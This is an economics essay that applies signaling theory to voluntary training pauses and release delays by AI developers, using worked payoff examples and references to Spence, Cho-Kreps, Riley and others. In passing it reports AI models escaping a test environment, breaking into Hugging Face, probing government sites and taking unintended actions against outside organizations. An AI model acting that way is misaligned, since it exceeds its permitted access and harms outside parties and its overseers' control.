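# Voluntary restraint as a costly signal of an AI developer's caution

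## What it means for restraint to reveal a developer's type

Voluntary restraint by an AI developer is a pause in training, a delayed release or a safety expense that no law or contract requires. OpenAI twice paused training work on its most advanced models in the second half of 2026, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic began limiting the internet access of its newest models. Such acts may both lower the risk that an AI system does harm and provide evidence about the company that performs them. Signaling theory, a branch of economics that dates from the 1970s, studies choices that let an observer infer a trait known to the chooser but not to the observer.

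A developer's type here is its level of caution, meaning how much revenue, time and market position it would give up to lower risk. The people who run a company have a fair idea of how much they would give up, but regulators, rival developers, job applicants, customers and investors do not. Asking the company tells them little, because a developer that would give up nothing has the same reason to claim to be cautious as one that would give up a great deal. For instance, OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it is pacing its work, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That may well be true, but a company with no interest in safety could have published the same paragraph.

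### Types, audiences and beliefs

Economists treat the problem as a game between two players. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the standard version, in which a sender knows something about itself that a receiver does not. The sender chooses an observable act, the signal. The receiver sees the signal, draws a conclusion and responds. Both players' payoffs depend on the sender's hidden trait, the signal and the response.

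For AI, the sender is a developer, and the hidden trait is its type, meaning how much it will give up over the long run to lower risk. The simplest model has two types. A careful developer values lower risk for its own sake. A careless developer does not, though it still takes precautions that benefit it in other ways. The receiver is an audience, meaning anyone who observes the developer and acts on what they see. B is the developer's reward for being believed careful, such as lighter regulation or easier hiring.

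An audience starts with a prior belief, the probability it gives to the developer being careful before it sees anything, and ends with a posterior belief. Suppose a regulator's prior is 40 percent and the developer then pauses training. How far the regulator should move depends on how likely each type was to pause. With a prior of *p*, a probability *a* that a careful developer pauses and a probability *b* that a careless one does, Bayes's rule gives

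posterior = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If careful developers always pause in such circumstances and careless ones never do, the posterior is 100 percent. If both always pause, it stays at 40 percent. If careless developers pause half the time, then out of 100 developers, 40 careful ones and 30 careless ones pause, so the posterior is 40/70, or about 57 percent. The cost of the pause is not in the formula and matters only through its effect on how often each type pauses.

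Cheap talk is a statement that costs every type the same, usually nothing, whether or not it is true. It can still inform. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who can offer her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. Most professions of caution resemble the second case, since both types of developer want to be thought cautious. There are exceptions, such as when OpenAI told vendors about flaws its testing agents had found in software that its training systems relied on (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access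 over security risks*). Both sides presumably wanted the flaws fixed, so a vendor had little reason to doubt the message.

A costly signal may be informative when words are not. It is an observable act that reveals the sender's type because it costs one type more than the other. The classic example comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be, but productive people complete schooling with less time and effort. If employers pay a high enough wage to people with a certain amount of schooling, productive applicants find it worth acquiring and unproductive ones do not, so the employers' belief that schooled applicants are productive turns out to be correct. This can happen even if the schooling teaches nothing useful. Spence also noted that employers could not use schooling to distinguish the two groups if it cost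 both the same.

The schooling example also applies to AI developers, with weeks of restraint replacing years of school and B replacing the higher wage, as long as each extra week costs the careful developer less than the careless one. Economists call this requirement the single-crossing condition.

In an equilibrium, each type of developer chooses its best act given how the audience will respond, the audience responds as well as it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs match what the types actually do. In a separating equilibrium, careful and careless developers act differently, so the act reveals the type, as in the 100 percent case above. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike and the audience keeps its prior. In partial pooling, some careless developers copy the careful ones, so restraint raises the posterior a little, as in the 57 percent case.

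Pooling can occur even when everyone sends the signal. Spence showed that a whole population may rationally get schooling that carries no information, because employers would assume that anyone without it was unproductive. Similarly, if every developer announced a short pause before each large release for fear of looking careless without one, the pauses would not reveal which developers were cautious.

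The analogy with schooling is weaker in one respect. Spence's employers hire many people and later learn how productive each one is, which corrects mistaken beliefs about what schooling indicates. Outsiders watching AI see only a handful of developers and a few pauses, and there is no set date on which they learn a company's type, so their beliefs about what a pause indicates could stay wrong for years. However, Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build reputations, whereas AI developers are few, prominent and always in view, so outsiders can compare each new act with a company's record.

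### The forms restraint takes, and who can see them

A pause in training is the most visible form of restraint but also one of the hardest to inspect. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold after some of the work had resumed, 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September an internal research model reached the internet through a misconfiguration, and the company paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months, and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* dates the resumption of training to October 1. The employees who run the training jobs see a pause directly. A firm that rents out the computers might notice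 a drop in use, unless the developer uses the machines for other work. Nearly everyone else has to rely on the company's announcement.

Customers can more easily observe a delayed or limited release, since they know what they can buy. But people notice a delay only if they knew a release was coming. OpenAI has publicly named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether the model was otherwise ready to sell. Limits on a released model are easier to check, because customers see them when the model refuses a request.

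A developer's safety spending is hard to separate from its general costs. OpenAI estimated in August, 刘 reports, that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models, with large differences between tasks. It also spent heavily on having AI agents attack its training environments to find holes. Since October it has trained its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Investors and suppliers may see total spending on computing, but the total does not show how much went to safety. A developer can also let outsiders examine its systems. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to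 UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Such evaluators can test whether a defense holds, but it is harder for them to judge how much the company gave up to build it.

Moving staff to safety work is the form of restraint that insiders see best. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was shifting resources toward safety. Colleagues know who moved and whether they still do their old jobs, and a job applicant with friends at the company may hear about it, but a regulator or customer sees job titles at most.

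This all assumes that the restraint is voluntary. IANS mentions a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems, which followed Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model had taken unintended actions against outside organizations. Both types of developer more or less obey orders, so any later spending on containment that was done to comply is poor evidence of which developers are careful.

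### Lower risk, sincerity and information

Discussions of a pause tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether it lowered risk, whether the developer was sincere, and whether outsiders learned anything about the developer from it.

After its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI cut connections to the internet, searched for weaknesses and patched them. These repairs probably lowered risk, but a careless developer in the same position would also have wanted them, if only to avoid lawsuits and a repetition. Spence made the general point about schooling. If it is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone invests in it and it may stop distinguishing anyone. Safety measures whose benefits to the developer exceed their costs are welcome, but they are likewise weak evidence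 of its type.

Restraint can also reveal a developer's type while barely reducing risk. A developer might stop training for three months in the hope that its researchers will find a reliable test for deceptive behavior in models. If they find none and its rivals carry on, risk hardly changes. But if no careless developer would have given up three months for such a hope, the audience now knows that this one is cautious. Once a pause is too long for a careless developer to copy, extending it uses up resources without revealing anything more about the developer's type. The same is true in Spence's example, where asking for more schooling than is needed to keep the groups apart uses up resources without sorting them any better.

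In the basic model, a pause can reveal a developer's type only if a careful developer expects it to improve safety. The careful developer finds restraint less burdensome because it values that expected gain, so a pause that everybody knew to be pointless would burden both types equally and could not separate them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom InfoCom cites, questioned whether the safety benefits of cutting training off from the internet justified the operating burden for a company that did it alone, since research teams would practically have to move into the data centers. Even if he is right about the benefits, the measure could still be informative if a careful developer would have expected enough from it to accept a burden that a careless one would refuse.

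A developer's type is a lasting trait, while sincerity concerns the motive for a single act, so a careful developer may pause for publicity and a careless one may pause out of sincere alarm at a particular fault. A signal also doesn't have to be intended. Spence remarked that an applicant who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling."

OpenAI's August pause may have been weak evidence of caution, even if it was sincere. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company would act if it felt capabilities were outrunning safety work. 刘 quotes online commenters who wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and who pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell the difference. The commenters offered no evidence that a run had failed, but their point doesn't depend on it. If a careless developer with a disappointing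 run would have made the same announcement, it should make outsiders only slightly more confident that OpenAI is cautious.

The cost of the pause is informative about a developer's type only if it would have deterred a careful company more than a careless one, or the reverse. The same article relays reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed. These reports suggest that the pause came at an expensive moment and that delay was unwelcome, but it would have been unwelcome to either kind of company.

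### Beneficence signaling

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) is the fullest application of these ideas to AI developers' public conduct as a whole. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers can express that their technology and methods are good for society. These include deliberate gestures such as ethical principles, press releases and agreement to independent audits. They also include whatever else outsiders can observe, because companies cannot choose which of their acts other people treat as evidence. On this view, a decision to continue training after an accident could be a signal just as much as a decision to stop.

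Rosenstock holds that an act means what its audience has reason to infer from it, given what the audience believes about the developer's knowledge and incentives. The developer's intention does not determine this meaning, and outsiders cannot detect it anyway. They can look for acts that would be hard to perform if what they are supposed to indicate were false. In Rosenstock's example from biology, a gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle cannot easily do the same. Harmless frogs, by contrast, can and do have the bright colors of poisonous ones.

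Different audiences can therefore learn different things from one act. Rosenstock lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as receivers with separate standpoints. An engineer weighing a job offer might take the September pause as a sign that safety staff have influence, while a rival might mainly see that the company lost a month of progress. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the company polices itself, or that it had lost control of its systems. They could all be reasoning correctly, because they start from different priors and care about different traits.

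The account also gives some reason to doubt the two-type model's assumption that a developer's type is fixed. Rosenstock observes that the people who write a company's ethical principles may honestly mean them, while the document remains useless for predicting what the company will do. A company is made up of many people working under changing management and financial strain. If its caution depends on who runs it, a pause in 2026 is evidence about the company as it was in 2026, and an audience that treats caution as permanent will trust that evidence for too long.

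Rosenstock also claims that a signal loses its meaning over time if outsiders reward it and developers can produce it without having the trait it is meant to show. Similarly, a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. Vague terms lose their meaning faster than exact ones because their misuse is harder to detect. "Pause" can describe a halt to all training or, as in August, a two-week halt to one sort of training while smaller runs continued.

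Rosenstock's paper is conceptual and does not measure how quickly any of this happens among AI developers. Similar behavior at two companies does not prove that it happens, either. InfoCom notes that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and each had its own reasons to act. Whatever the motive, an audience can learn little about which company is more careful from a step that both took.

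## When a pause separates careful developers from careless ones

Some simple arithmetic shows how long a pause has to be before it is good evidence of caution. Suppose that a developer pauses for *t* weeks and that the audience's response is worth B times its posterior belief to the developer. A developer that fully convinces the audience receives B, one that leaves it at 50 percent receives half of B, and one that the audience takes for careless receives nothing. Each week costs a careful developer *c* and a careless one *d*, where *d* is larger. So

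payoff = B × posterior − weekly cost × *t*.

The examples below use B = 60, *d* = 10 and *c* = 4, which can stand for millions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

### Which pauses separate

Suppose the audience expects careful developers to pause for a certain number of weeks and takes anyone who pauses for less to be careless. A careless developer can then skip the pause and receive nothing, or copy the careful developer and receive B − *dt*. Copying doesn't pay if *t* is at least B/*d*. A careful developer receives B − *ct* if it pauses and nothing if it does not, so it is willing to pause as long as *t* is at most B/*c*. Both conditions hold when

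B/*d* ≤ *t* ≤ B/*c*.

With the numbers above, any pause from 6 to 15 weeks separates the two types. The table gives each developer's payoff if the audience believes that whoever makes the pause is careful.

| Length of pause | Careful developer | Careless developer that copies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 48 | 30 | Careless developers copy |
| 6 weeks | 36 | 0 | The types separate |
| 10 weeks | 20 | −40 | The types separate |
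| 15 weeks | 0 | −90 | The types separate |
| 18 weeks | −12 | −120 | Nobody pauses |

If the pause lasts exactly six weeks, a careless developer gains nothing by copying it, and economists usually assume that it then won't. With a pause one day longer, copying would leave the careless developer worse off, so the assumption wouldn't be needed.

Single crossing makes the range possible. Sobel's condition is that if a lower type is willing to send a higher signal in return for a better response, a higher type must strictly prefer to. A careful developer will add a week to its pause if this raises the audience's belief by about 7 percentage points (4/60), whereas a careless one needs about 17 points (10/60). If the rise is between those two figures, only the careful developer will add the week.

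The shortest separating pause, B/*d*, depends on the reward and on the careless developer's costs. If the reward doubles to 120, that pause doubles to 12 weeks, and careless developers start to imitate the six-week pause that used to be convincing. An audience that rewards restraint more generously therefore has to require a longer pause before it is convinced.

After the shortest separating pause, the careful developer keeps B(1 − *c*/*d*), which is 36 in the example. If the audience could observe its type directly, it would receive the full 60 without pausing. It loses the other 24 because the audience can't, and Sobel finds that in the standard model every type except the lowest loses something for this reason.

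When there are more types of developer, the most careful one has to pause longer to set itself apart. Sobel's procedure for finding the pauses starts with the lowest type and works upward. Suppose there is also a moderately careful developer, which loses 7 a week and would receive 30 if the audience knew its type. The careless developer doesn't pause. The moderate one pauses for three weeks, just long enough that a careless one would not copy it for a reward of 30, and keeps 9. The most careful developer must now pause for about 7.3 weeks instead of 6, because its closest imitator is now the moderate developer, which is nearly as careful and would copy a shorter pause rather than keep its 9.

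### Why the shortest pause is usually selected

A range from 6 to 15 weeks is a weak prediction. Ten weeks could persist as the norm only because the audience would take a seven-week pause as a sign of carelessness, and if nobody ever pauses for seven weeks, no evidence would contradict that belief.

Most economists reject such beliefs as unreasonable. *Silver Signals* (Riley 2001), a survey of the field, explains the usual argument, the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987. Suppose the norm is ten weeks and a developer resumes training after seven. A careless developer could not gain from this. Even if the audience were fully convinced that it was careful, it would get 60 − 70 = −10, compared with zero for not pausing. A careful developer could gain, because it would get 32 instead of the 20 it gets from a ten-week pause. The audience should therefore conclude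 that the developer is careful, and the ten-week norm collapses. The same argument works against every norm longer than six weeks.

Riley (1979), in *Informational Equilibrium*, had already made an argument that leads to the shortest pause, based on competition among the uninformed, who here are the customers. If large customers offer favorable contracts to developers that have paused, and one asks for a ten-week pause, another can ask for eight weeks and attract the careful developers, while careless ones still lose by copying them. This competition pushes the requirement down to six weeks, below which careless developers start to copy.

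A customer might instead ask for no pause and offer every developer an average reward of, say, 42. But another customer could respond by offering 55 for a two-week pause. Careful developers would switch because they would net 47, while careless ones would stay because they would net only 35 by switching. The first customer would then be overpaying for careless developers. Riley calls an outcome "reactive" if the prospect of such responses deters new offers like the first customer's, and he found that only one outcome qualifies. Fernandez and Engers (1987) proved the result under very general conditions. Economists also call the cheapest separating equilibrium the Riley outcome (Noldeke and van Damme, 1990).

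The argument from competition seems to apply better to customers and investors than to regulators. A developer cannot switch to a national regulator that requires a shorter pause, so a regulator used to ten-week pauses could keep expecting them. The intuitive criterion applies even without competition, but only if the audience can reason correctly about a pause nobody has made before.

Sobel points out that the shortest separating pause depends on which types of developer exist, not on how common each type is. One careless developer in a thousand is therefore enough to make all the careful ones pause for six weeks, although none of them would pause if there were no careless developers. He considers this unreasonable. In the example, if more than 60 percent of developers are careful, even the careful ones would do better if nobody paused and the audience relied on its prior.

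Riley's doubts in the 2001 survey come from this case. He finds it hard to defend the intuitive criterion without also accepting a stricter test, by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, in which the audience considers whether both types might have made an unexpected choice. The separating outcome fails that test when careless developers are rare enough. He concludes that the better type's cost must be lower by a large enough margin. In the example, separation passes the stricter test only if the share of careful developers is at most 1 − *c*/*d*, which is 60 percent when *c* is 4 and 20 percent when *c* is 8.

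If separation is not stable, the audience's beliefs may cycle. Riley describes an evolutionary model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which employers set this year's wages by last year's experience. In the case of developers, suppose that 70 percent are careful and that everyone pauses for five weeks. The audience learns that a pause doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones and sets the reward at only 42. Careless developers lose 50 by pausing, so they stop. The audience then sees that only careful developers still pause and raises the reward to 60, and the careless ones start pausing again. Riley thought the model naive, because employers would presumably notice the cycle. The model also fits AI poorly, since outsiders seldom learn whether a developer was careful.

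### Where the difference in cost comes from

Both types might lose 10 a week in sales and market position. But if the careful developer values each week's reduction in risk at 6, its net weekly loss is 10 − 6 = 4.

The careful developer's cost therefore depends on what it expects the pause to achieve. If it thinks rivals will carry on and undo most of the benefit, it may value each week at only 2, which raises its net cost to 8 a week. A six-week pause still separates careful developers from careless ones, but it leaves the careful developer with 12 instead of 36. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories continued to advance. If a developer took this literally, it could not use a pause to prove its caution, however much it cared about risk.

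On the other hand, a pause that achieves a lot may separate careful developers from careless ones without any extra sacrifice by the careful. The first weeks of safety work probably find the worst faults, so suppose that a careful developer values the first week of a pause at 21, the second at 19, and so on, falling by 2 each week. If each week costs 10, it would pause for six weeks even if nobody were watching, because the sixth week is worth 11 to it and the seventh only 9. Six weeks is also enough to deter a careless developer, so the careful one gives up nothing extra to be believed. If each week were worth 2 less, it would choose to pause for only five weeks if nobody were watching, and adding the sixth to be believed would lose it just 1.

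A pause can be good evidence of caution if a careless developer would not have paused, even when the careful developer makes no sacrifice for the sake of the audience. This weakens the common objection that safety work is not a signal because the developer would have done it anyway.

### When single crossing fails

Some people at AI companies believe the world is safer if a cautious developer stays in front. For a careful developer that believes this, pausing has a cost that a careless one doesn't bear, because each week brings a less cautious rival closer to the lead. Suppose this adds 7 a week. The careful developer's net cost rises from 4 to 11, above the careless developer's 10. It will now pause for at most 60/11, or about 5.5 weeks, but a careless developer would copy any pause shorter than 6 weeks, so no pause separates them.

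An audience that sees such a developer carry on training would be wrong to conclude that it is careless. Suppose that a third of developers are careful and value their lead in this way, a third are careful and do not, and a third are careless. For each week of a pause, a developer in the first group loses 11, one in the second loses 4, and one in the third loses 10. If only the second group pauses, the developers that carry on are half careful and half careless, and the audience pays them 30 each. A careless developer would now gain only 30 by being taken for careful, so a three-week pause is enough to deter it, and pausing still proves that a developer is careful.

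Wealth can also reverse which developer loses more by pausing. A careless developer with large reserves and other sources of income might lose only 3 a week. A careful one that needs to raise money soon might lose 12, or 6 after subtracting the benefit of lower risk. The rich careless developer would copy any pause shorter than 20 weeks, and the poor careful one would not pause for more than 10.

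If rich careless developers are rare, a pause remains fairly good evidence of caution. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 40 are careful with a weekly cost of 4, 55 are careless with a cost of 10, and 5 are careless with a cost of 3. If the careful developers and the 5 rich careless ones pause, the probability that a developer who pauses is careful is 40/45, or about 89 percent, and the reward is about 53. A pause of about 5.3 weeks deters the other 55 careless developers.

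But the argument for the shortest pause weakens. Riley discusses a similar case, in which a few low-quality consultants can acquire the signal almost as easily as good ones, or more easily. The intuitive criterion then has much less force, because an unexpected choice that would benefit a good consultant would also benefit those few bad ones. Likewise, an audience that saw an unusually short pause could not be sure it came from a careful developer, so norms of longer pauses might survive.

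Which developer loses more from an extra week of pausing may also depend on how long the pause has lasted. A careful developer might lose only 4 a week for the first eight weeks, because it is fixing known faults and still has its lead. After that it might lose 20 a week as less cautious rivals overtake it, while the careless developer loses 10 a week throughout. When the reward is 60, a six-week pause separates the types as before. When the reward is 150, deterring the careless developer takes 15 weeks, and the careful one would lose 172, more than the reward. A larger reward can therefore make separation impossible, which never happens when weekly losses are constant.

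Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, analyze a general version of this reversal with a continuous range of types. Types below a threshold choose different actions and so reveal themselves. Above it, quite different types pool in pairs, with both members of a pair choosing the same action. The signal rises with type up to a point and may then fall. If developers' costs followed this pattern, the longest pause might not come from the most careful developer, and an audience could confuse an extremely careful developer with a fairly careful one.

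### When the timing of a release is the signal

In the model so far, a longer pause is the more cautious choice. However, developers also learn during a delay about whether an AI model is safe and whether it will sell. Economists have studied similar decisions by firms that can make an irreversible investment now or wait. Waiting has value because the firm may find out that it should not invest.

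Grenadier and Malenko (2011), in *Real options signaling games with applications to corporate finance*, show that a firm changes when it invests if outsiders draw conclusions from the timing. The firm tends to invest too early if it benefits from outsiders thinking the investment will pay off well, and to wait too long if it benefits from them thinking it will pay off poorly.

A regulator may take an AI developer's pause as a sign of caution, while investors take it as a sign of a weak product. Suppose the investors' doubts make either type lose another 2 a week, so that the careful developer loses 6 and the careless one 12. The shortest separating pause falls from 6 weeks to 5, but the careful developer keeps only 30 instead of 36. The equal extra loss makes a short pause more convincing, but it leaves the careful developer worse off because its weekly loss rises from 40% to 50% of the careless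 developer's.

Signaling can also require a good firm to hurry. In *More Haste, Less Speed?* (Bobtcheff and Levy, 2015), an entrepreneur needs a loan to launch a project that may be worthless. While the entrepreneur waits, a worthless project may produce bad news but a good one never does, so the absence of bad news is encouraging. Some entrepreneurs learn faster than others, and the bank can see how long they have waited but not how fast they learn. After the same wait without bad news, a fast learner has more reason to be confident than a slow one and deserves cheaper credit.

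A fast learner needs stronger evidence before investing, because waiting is more useful to it, but it also gathers that evidence sooner. An early launch may therefore come from a fast learner that is already confident or from a slow learner that saw no point in waiting. Single crossing fails because neither type always prefers waiting more strongly than the other.

Bobtcheff and Levy find that the fast learner can best distinguish itself when its advantage in information is greatest. At the start neither type has learned anything, and after a very long wait both would know nearly everything, so the advantage first grows and then shrinks. If the fast learner detects bad news at rate *f* and the slow one at rate *s*, the difference in their chances of having caught a worthless project peaks at

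time = (ln *f* − ln *s*) / (*f* − *s*).

If the fast learner's monthly rate is 0.5 and the slow learner's is 0.125, the peak comes after about 3.7 months. If the slow learner's rate is 0.4 instead, the peak comes after about 2.2 months. A fast learner that has to distort its timing moves toward the peak, so it waits longer if it would otherwise have invested before the peak and invests sooner if it would have invested after it. The journal version, Bobtcheff and Levy (2017), also finds hurried investment when learning is fast enough and delayed investment otherwise.

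The size of the distortion depends on how much of the entrepreneur's own money is at stake. If enough is at stake, a slow learner is unwilling to copy, so both types can invest on the dates they would have chosen anyway. This resembles the case of the careful developer that would have paused for six weeks even if nobody were watching. If too little is at stake, the two types may invest on the same date, and the bank learns nothing from the timing.

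The hidden trait in this model is speed of learning, not caution, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. Still, a developer with good safety tests learns more from a month without signs of trouble than one with poor tests, and it may reasonably release sooner. An audience that knows only the length of the delay could mistake thorough testing for haste. The role of the entrepreneur's own money also suggests that release dates would be more informative if developers had to pay for more of the harm caused by a faulty AI system.

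Reputation can distort timing even when nobody is borrowing. In *Investment Timing and Reputation*, Shahanaghi (2024) considers someone who wants to be thought good at learning and is rewarded for both speed and accuracy. This person may invest earlier or later than someone with no reputation to protect would.

Stopping a project can also be a signal. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep bad projects going because abandoning them would look like an admission of poor quality. When a public shock forces a few projects to close regardless of quality, many other managers close theirs too, since outsiders can no longer tell why any particular project ended. A developer with a disappointing training run might similarly wait for an industry-wide incident before announcing a pause. A pause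 that coincides with others after such an incident is therefore weaker evidence of caution than one a developer makes alone.

### What waiting costs

Qi's preprint offers a way to think about the size of the weekly cost for AI developers. Two firms each choose when to release a system that improves with development time. Waiting delays revenue and risks letting the rival release first, but it produces a better product. In the baseline example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market and the other gets 30 percent. Qi assumes these shares rather than measuring them, and describes the paper as preliminary and incomplete.

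A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, in the example's arbitrary units, because until then the gain in quality outweighs the delay in revenue. Competition brings the release forward to 0.38, so the main cost of waiting is the loss of first place. By Qi's formulas, a firm that could release first at time 1 but lets its rival do so loses about 46 percent of its payoff, even though it then takes until 2.40 to build a better system. If neither firm has released before time 2.40, the one that then lets its rival go first loses 57 percent.

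At time 0.38, however, a firm loses nothing by giving up first place, because by then leading is worth no more than following. In Qi's account, both firms release at that moment. But if they share the market equally, each would earn about 40 percent more by waiting until 2.40 and accepting the smaller share, so it seems more likely that one firm would lead and the other would follow. A developer that lets a rival go first may therefore be making a large sacrifice or none, depending on how far the race has gone.

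If Qi is right about where the cost comes from, the assumption of a constant weekly cost is misleading. Suppose that waiting costs either type only 2 a week, plus a single loss of 60 if a rival takes the lead after week five. For a reward of 60, a careless developer would copy a four-week pause, which costs it 8, but not a six-week pause, which costs 72. A careful developer that values the lower risk at 6 a week would bear a net cost of 36 for the six-week pause, which is still less than the reward. Outsiders would then learn more from whether the developer let a rival take the lead than from how long it waited.

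Qi's model has no hidden types, so it shows little about how far costs differ between careful and careless developers. It does give some idea of how much caution changes the preferred release date. In the baseline, a planner that considered harm to society would release at 2.64, only about a tenth later than a firm that cared about profit alone and had no rival. Caution would therefore be hard to detect from the release date of a developer with no competitors. Qi also sketches a way for a firm to signal the quality of its system, by publishing a research paper before selling the product. Only a firm with a good enough system can afford to do this, but a careless developer with an excellent system could do it too.

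## When careful and careless developers make the same cheap gestures

A careful developer may prefer that the audience never learns its type. With the earlier numbers (a reward of 60 for being believed careful, and weekly costs of 4 for a careful developer and 10 for a careless one), it keeps 36 if it pauses long enough to prove its type. Suppose the audience initially puts the probability that a developer is careful at 0.7. If nobody pauses, every developer receives 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is 6 more than a careful developer keeps by pausing.

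Whatever the size of the reward, a careful developer prefers pooling whenever the prior exceeds 1 − *c*/*d*, which is 0.6 here. Careless developers always prefer pooling because it gives them some of the reward without giving anything up.

### Why pooling on no pause is fragile

An outcome can be unstable even if both types of developer like it. The intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps, which ruled out needlessly long pauses in the separating case, also works against pauses that are too short. When a developer does something unexpected, the criterion has the audience rule out any type that could not gain from the act even if the audience were convinced it was careful.

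Suppose that nobody pauses and one developer then stops training for *t* weeks. Either type of developer receives 42 without pausing. A careless developer could get at most 60 − 10*t* from the pause, so it would lose by pausing for more than 1.8 weeks. A careful developer could get up to 60 − 4*t*, so it could gain from any pause shorter than 4.5 weeks. A pause between 1.8 and 4.5 weeks therefore identifies the developer as careful. With a three-week pause, the careful developer could get 48 and the careless one 30. Cho and Kreps describe such a move as an implicit speech in which the developer asks the audience to believe it is careful because a careless company could not have gained by doing the same.

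The speech's weakness is that it relies on careless developers continuing to receive 42 without pausing, which would not last. Once all the careful developers have paused for three weeks, the audience knows that the rest are careless and gives them nothing. A careless developer can then get 30 by copying the pause or nothing by not copying it, so it copies, and careful developers have to pause for six weeks to distinguish themselves. Careful developers end up with 36 and careless ones with zero, so everyone is worse off than when nobody paused. Riley's doubts about the criterion when careless developers are rare apply here too.

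The same reasoning applies if every developer already makes a short pause. Whatever the length of that pause, a developer can show that it is careful by adding between 1.8 and 4.5 weeks. So if audiences reason as Cho and Kreps suggest, pooling lasts only where a developer cannot add about two more weeks or where nobody would notice if it did.

### Gestures with a ceiling

Many gestures can signal only a limited amount of caution. A company can sign a pledge or decline to, but signing doesn't set it apart from rivals that also sign. Outsiders may be unable to tell a two-week pause from a six-week one, in which case the extra month gives them no further evidence of caution.

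Suppose that two weeks is the longest pause an audience can observe. Both types of developer pause for two weeks, because doing so leaves the careful one with 42 − 8 = 34 and the careless one with 42 − 20 = 22, while either would look careless and get nothing if it skipped the pause. The audience sees every developer make a real sacrifice, but its belief that a given developer is careful stays at 0.7 because both types pause.

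The types could also pool on a slightly shorter pause, because the intuitive criterion only rules out pooling on pauses below 0.2 weeks. Economists often apply a stricter test called D1. Under D1, the audience attributes an unexpected act to the type that would do it for the smaller gain in reputation. An extra half week lowers a careful developer's payoff by 2 and a careless one's by 5. The careful developer would therefore add it if doing so raised the audience's belief that it is careful by just over 3 percentage points, while the careless one would need a rise of more than 8. The audience therefore attributes the longer pause to the careful developer, careless developers copy it, and the shared pause lengthens until it reaches the ceiling.

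A ceiling of five weeks leads to partial pooling. If every careless developer copied a five-week pause, each would get 42 − 50 = −8, so some would stop. If none copied it, a pause would bring the full 60, and a careless developer would gain 10 by copying it. Careless developers are indifferent between pausing and not pausing when a pause brings exactly 50, which requires a posterior of 50/60, or 0.83. Out of 100 developers, the 70 careful ones pause and so do 14 of the 30 careless ones, because 70/84 is 0.83. Each careless developer copies with a probability of about 0.47. The audience learns rather little from a pause, but can be certain that a developer that doesn't pause is careless.

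| Longest visible pause | Careless developers that copy | Belief after a pause | Careful developer keeps | Careless developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | – | 0.70 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 weeks | All | 0.70 | 34 | 22 |
| 4.2 weeks | All | 0.70 | 25.2 | 0 |
| 5 weeks | 47 percent | 0.83 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | None | 1.00 | 36 | 0 |

The careful developer does worst when the ceiling is 4.2 weeks, because the pause is then expensive but still too short to deter anyone. If the current ceiling is two weeks, raising it to three or four hurts the careful developer, and raising it helps only if the new ceiling is more than about 5.7 weeks. A careful company could therefore reasonably oppose a modest strengthening of an industry pledge while supporting a drastic one, and an audience should not take that opposition as a sign of carelessness.

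### When copying gets cheaper

If the weekly cost of a pause to careless developers falls from 10 to 6, they all copy the five-week pause, because each still gains 12 (42 − 30). The posterior probability that a pausing developer is careful then drops from 0.83 back to 0.7. With no ceiling on the length of a pause, a careful developer could still set itself apart, but it would have to pause for ten weeks and would be left with 20.

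*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies a case in which AI itself makes imitation easier. It is about signals of ability in general, such as a job applicant's cover letter, not AI companies' caution. Senders have high or low ability. They can produce a written "artifact" with or without paid help from AI, and they can also provide evidence that AI cannot easily fake, such as a supervised work trial. The employer sees the letter but not how the applicant wrote it.

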